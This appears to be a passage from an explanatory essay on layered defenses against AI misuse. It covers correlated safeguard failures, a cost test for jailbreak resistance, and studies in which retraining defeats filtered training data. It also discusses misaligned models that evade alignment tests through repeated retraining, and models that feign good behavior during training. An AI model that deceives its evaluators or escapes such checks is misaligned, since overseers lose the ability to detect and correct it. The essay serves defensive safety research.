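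./techtipsy complains angrily that honest engineers have to ask for approval while criminals use downloadable models without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues leave such models out of their safety case and suggest that a developer would need a different argument for them, such as that society can withstand the misuse.

Downloadable models also limit the benefit of account controls on a private model. An attacker won't pay for 1,000 accounts if a free model gives the same help. Bans, identity checks and fast repair protect the public only where the private model offers dangerous help that no downloadable model can match. The range of such help shrinks whenever someone releases a more capable downloadable model.

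## Is another layer worth more than a stronger one?

A developer with a fixed budget can add a safeguard or improve an existing one. The better choice depends mostly on how many of the attacks that get past the first layer would also get past the second.

### The value of a second layer

A second layer matters only for attacks that the first one misses. If the first layer's leakage is L1, adding a second lowers the leakage by:

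gain = L1 × (1 − P(second misses | first misses))

P(second misses | first misses) is the second layer's miss rate among attacks that got past the first. The table applies the formula to the two 10% layers from earlier and compares adding a second layer with improving the first.

| What the developer buys | Leakage afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A second 10% layer, independent of the first | 1% | 9 points |
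| A second 10% layer, φ = 0.5 | 5.5% | 4.5 points |
| A second 10% layer that always misses with the first | 10% | None |
| An improvement that halves the first layer's leakage | 5% | 5 points |

At equal cost, adding a second layer beats halving the first layer's leakage only if the new layer stops more than half of what the first one misses. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, the correlation between their misses (φ) has to be below about 0.44. In Yang's tests, adding a second judge had about the same effect as halving the first judge's leakage, while adding the list of rules had the same effect as cutting it to about an eighth.

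A layer's own leak rate can be a poor guide to its value. Suppose the developer can add either a filter that leaks 5% of attacks but whose misses are correlated with the first layer's (φ = 0.5), or an independent filter that leaks 30%. Of the attacks that get past the first layer, the correlated filter misses 38% and the independent one misses 30%, so the independent filter is the better choice even though it leaks six times as much in an ordinary test.

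An extra layer is worth less if the attacker can solve the layers one at a time, because the attempts needed for each layer then add instead of multiplying. If one layer lets through 10% of attempts, the attacker needs 10 attempts on average to get past it. Halving that leakage raises the average to 20, but so does adding a second, independent layer with the same 10% leakage, so the new layer has no advantage over the stronger one.

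### The case for more layers

One reason to add layers is that improving a single layer gets harder with each improvement. OscarD gives the example of nuclear deterrence, where the thousandth warhead adds far less than the tenth. Suppose halving a filter's leakage costs $1 million the first time, $2 million the second and $4 million the third, while a new layer that would also halve the leakage costs $3 million. A developer should improve the filter twice and then buy the new layer.

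Another reason is that people are bad at proving that a defense works. Even code that experts have checked carefully may contain an unknown flaw, so OscarD recommends not relying too much on any one barrier. A weak layer can also delay attackers and expose them, as a military outpost does when it slows an invading army and reports its position. The gain formula leaves out this benefit. A filter that blocks few attacks may still be worth having if its flags lead the developer to attackers' accounts.

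Supporters of missile defense made a similar case in the 1980s for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's research program on defenses against Soviet missiles. *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), a White House directive to officials, argued that layers increase confidence in the whole system and make the attacker's task harder.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay by the researcher Sam Bowman, proposes many "largely-independent" lines of defense against models that might themselves have harmful aims, rather than against people who misuse them. The developer would inspect the model's internals, try to provoke bad behavior and monitor the model after release. If any of these methods revealed a warning sign, the developer would return to an earlier stage of training and try again. Bowman doesn't think any single method is robust enough to rely on,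 but expects about half a dozen, done well, to catch dangerous misalignment in early systems with roughly human-level abilities.

The proposal has its own retry problem, because a developer who keeps retraining until a model passes may end up with one that is still misaligned but evades the tests. Suppose every retrained model is misaligned, and each test independently misses half of such models. Six tests together would miss one in 64, so after about 44 models there would be an even chance that at least one had passed them all. With only two tests, it would take two or three models. Bowman similarly estimates that thousands of rounds might do no serious damage with a full set of excellent tests, but that even a handful could be too many with two or three tests.

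### The case for a stronger layer

OscarD's main objection to layering is that many weak layers may add little against a capable attacker. No collection of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs will stop government hackers who know of flaws that nobody else has found. Chris Leong, a commenter on the essay, compares weak layers to a line of six children in front of a tank.

Suppose each weak layer lets through 10% of novices' attempts but 90% of experts' attempts. Three independent weak layers would let through 0.1% of novices' attempts and 73% of experts'. A single strong layer that lets through 10% of both would let through 100 times as many novice attempts but only about a seventh as many expert attempts. So the right choice depends on which attackers the developer worries about most, and averaging leakage over both groups would hide this difference.

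More layers also make the defense harder to check, and they can interfere with each other, as the voting scheme and the standing instruction probably did in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack. Suppose a new layer cuts leakage from 0.1% to 0.05%, but has a 1% chance of introducing a software bug that lets through 10% of attacks. The expected leakage rises to 0.15%, so the developer would do better not to add the layer.

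Another commenter, zeshen, replied that safety engineers never meant multiple barriers to excuse weak ones. In their view, even a very good barrier sometimes fails, so a system should have more than one. OscarD answered that limited budgets force a choice between a few strong layers and many weaker ones.

These two positions are compatible. A developer guarding against a catastrophe has good reason to want a second barrier behind even an excellent first one, and still has to decide how to divide the money between them. But safety engineers mostly deal with accidents, and a weak barrier is worth less against attackers than against accidents because attackers look for the weakest point.

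### Nitze's test

Missile defense planners faced the same budget question, but their opponent could also spend money in response. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Reagan, proposed a test for this in a speech in Philadelphia on February 20, 1985. The State Department's *Editorial Note* describes the speech as the basis for the American position in coming talks with the Soviet Union. TIME reported that Nitze wanted any new defense to be able to survive an attack on itself and to be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding defense had to cost less than adding enough offense to overcome it. Otherwise, the Soviet Union could build more missiles.

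Reagan made the test official policy three months later. The White House directive called it "much more than an economic argument", because the aim was to give the Soviet Union a reason not to build more weapons. Arms Control Wonk's *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (2010) also describes it as a clever political move. Officials who wanted an arms deal had set a common-sense standard that was hard for their rivals to dispute and that their rivals' ambitious defense plans couldn't meet.

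Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger disliked the test because he feared that critics would use it against any first deployment, according to an early 1987 White House staff memo by Tobey and Steiner in *SDI Briefing*. A new defense has large fixed costs, which are hard to include when comparing one more interceptor with one more warhead. Tobey and Steiner thought this was a fair point, but they kept the test because dropping it would have hurt the program politically.

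An attacker can still add a missile for far less than it would cost to defend against it from space. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate that 7,800 interceptors in space could engage only 10 targets at once. If the number needed grows in proportion, covering an eleventh target would take about 780 more satellites, each lasting only five years. They would cost about $17 billion at the estimated $22 million per satellite given in SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*.

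#### The cost ratio for AI safeguards

For AI safeguards, the equivalent is:

cost ratio = what a layer costs the developer / what it adds to attackers' costs

A layer passes Nitze's test if the ratio of its cost to the cost it adds for attackers is below 1. Suppose a layer costs $1 million a year and raises the average search for a jailbreak from 1,000 attempts to 10,000. At 10 cents an attempt, each attacker pays $900 more. If 2,000 attackers a year search separately, they pay an extra $1.8 million, and the ratio is about 0.6. If one of them finds a jailbreak and the other 1,999 copy it, only the first pays the extra $900, and the ratio is about 1,100.

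These inputs are invented, but they show that the result depends heavily on whether attackers share jailbreaks. A layer can pass the test when attackers work alone but fail it badly once someone publishes a jailbreak. Fast repair improves the ratio because attackers have to search again.

Failing Nitze's test matters less for AI companies than it did for Reagan, because the Soviet Union could afford to build more missiles, while a novice with $30,000 can't match a large company's spending. If a $1 million layer raises the cost of an attack from $10,000 to $50,000, the developer has spent $25 for every $1 it added to a single attacker's costs, but the novice can no longer afford the attack. For novices, a better test is whether a layer makes the attack cost more than they can pay. Nitze's test is more relevant against a government, which could easily pay $50,000.

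### Which layers fail for different reasons?

According to the formula, layers protect better when they fail under different conditions. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai compared seven methods for giving models good aims by judging whether each method would fail under each of seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in AI abilities or a model that pretends to be well behaved during training.

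Human feedback, AI feedback and the use of a weaker model to supervise a stronger one are inexpensive and fit easily into current training. Dung and Mai judge that all three would fail under five of the seven conditions. They think only one condition would clearly make both AI debate, in which two models argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity directly, fail. In that condition, a model learns the wrong lesson from its safety training and misbehaves in new situations.

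Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a method with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails when the others do. In their example, ten methods that each fail 10% of the time, always together, give less protection than one method that fails 1% of the time.

Their analysis is about misaligned models and is based on argument rather than measurement. Nobody knows yet whether debate and representation engineering would work well together. But developers can examine safeguards against misuse in the same way.

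| Layer | What it relies on | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Signs of harm in the conversation | A request that hides its purpose |
| Request and answer filters | Signs of harm in the text | A request that hides its purpose |
| Account monitoring | Patterns of behavior over time | A project split among accounts that the developer can't link |
| Identity checks | Knowing who the user is | A bought or borrowed identity |
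| Removing dangerous knowledge from training data | Gaps in what the model knows | An attacker who supplies the missing information or retrains the model |

These entries are judgments about likely causes, and only tests could show how much the layers overlap. The first two rows share a cause, so another text filter will probably help less than a layer from further down the table. The layer in the last row differs most from the others because it doesn't require anyone to recognize an attack.

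### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

If a model never learned how to make a weapon, a jailbreak that gets past every filter may still produce nothing useful. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered data. A keyword list flagged about 8% of the documents in the main training set as possibly related to biological threats. The strictest version of the filtering removed all the flagged documents, while a milder version used a classifier to clear some of them for the last phase of training.

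They then tested the models on public biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. In the harder format, where the model can't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering didn't reduce their general knowledge.

Filtering also held up well against retraining, the main threat to a downloadable model. The filtered models still resisted retraining after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text, while existing safeguards usually fail within several hundred steps.

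#### Combining filtering with another safeguard

O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking, a later round of training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics. The two safeguards have different weaknesses. A filtered model could still use a passage in the prompt that contained the answer, but circuit breaking prevented this. When they retrained the models on unrelated text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but filtering was unaffected.

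The combination did better than either safeguard alone against several attacks, but retraining followed by a prompt that contained the answer defeated each safeguard and the combination. This common-mode failure mainly affects models that people can download. Ordinary users of a private model can't retrain it freely, so the two safeguards could complement each other for longer there.

The developer of a private model could even make use of filtering's weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users, such as virologists, access to a database of the missing knowledge so they could still get help. They also point out that if dangerous information is easy to find online, a model that can search for it gives an attacker little extra help.

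As a third measure, O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on false information about biological threats, expecting this to add protection. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false documents often improved a filtered model's score.

Comparing chip time gives a rough version of Nitze's test. Filtering took about 1.5 days on 80 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours. The longest retraining attack took 17 hours on two slightly newer chips, or 34 chip-hours, so filtering used about 85 times as much chip time as the attack. The filtered models still partly resisted the attack at that point, so a successful one would have taken longer and the true ratio is lower. But one attacker could publish a retrained copy for everyone else to use. Filtering did add little to the computing power needed for training, since the classifier stage used less than 1% as much as training did.

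#### Later results

The resistance to retraining may be weaker than it first appeared. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retrained two of the same models on the benchmark's questions. On questions held back from the retraining, the unfiltered model scored 60% and the filtered one 45%. The filtered model scored 54% when retraining followed a preparatory step that took little compute and left the model's initial answers unchanged. With three runs of each, the remaining 6-point gap could easily be due to chance. A similar step designed to hinder retraining made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

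Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no protection against retraining once attackers can take such steps. They also prove that a model can contain no information about a task, by their measure, and still learn it in a single training step. Their attacks lasted 293 steps, while O'Brien and colleagues' lasted 10,000, so the results aren't directly comparable. The challenge also doesn't apply to a private model whose weights attackers can't change, because what matters there is whether the model has already learned the answer.

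Other results are more encouraging. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the equivalent fraction was only about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, though even the largest model was small by commercial standards.

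Rathi and Radford also checked whether filtering would weaken refusal training, since a model might need to know about a subject to recognize which requests to refuse. Earlier work on offensive language had found signs of this, but Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. So a developer can probably use filtering and refusal training together.

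The main practical difficulty is deciding what to remove from the training data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that caught 98% of the targeted material but discarded more than 8% of the training data, and only 44% of what it discarded was on target. Developers can instead confine the dangerous knowledge to one part of the model during training and then delete that part, which can work even if they have identified only half of the harmful examples. *DETER* (2026) uses the dangerous data during training to try to make the subject harder for the model to learn later.

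The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering works better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. Filtering could therefore help more with biological weapons than with computer attacks. The skills used in computer attacks are close to ordinary programming, so removing them would probably make the model worse at programming.

Several leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful material from training data, but when O'Brien and colleagues wrote, none had published exactly what it removed or how well the filter worked. Some newer models lack this layer for serious dangers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content but leaves filters for individual harms to future training.
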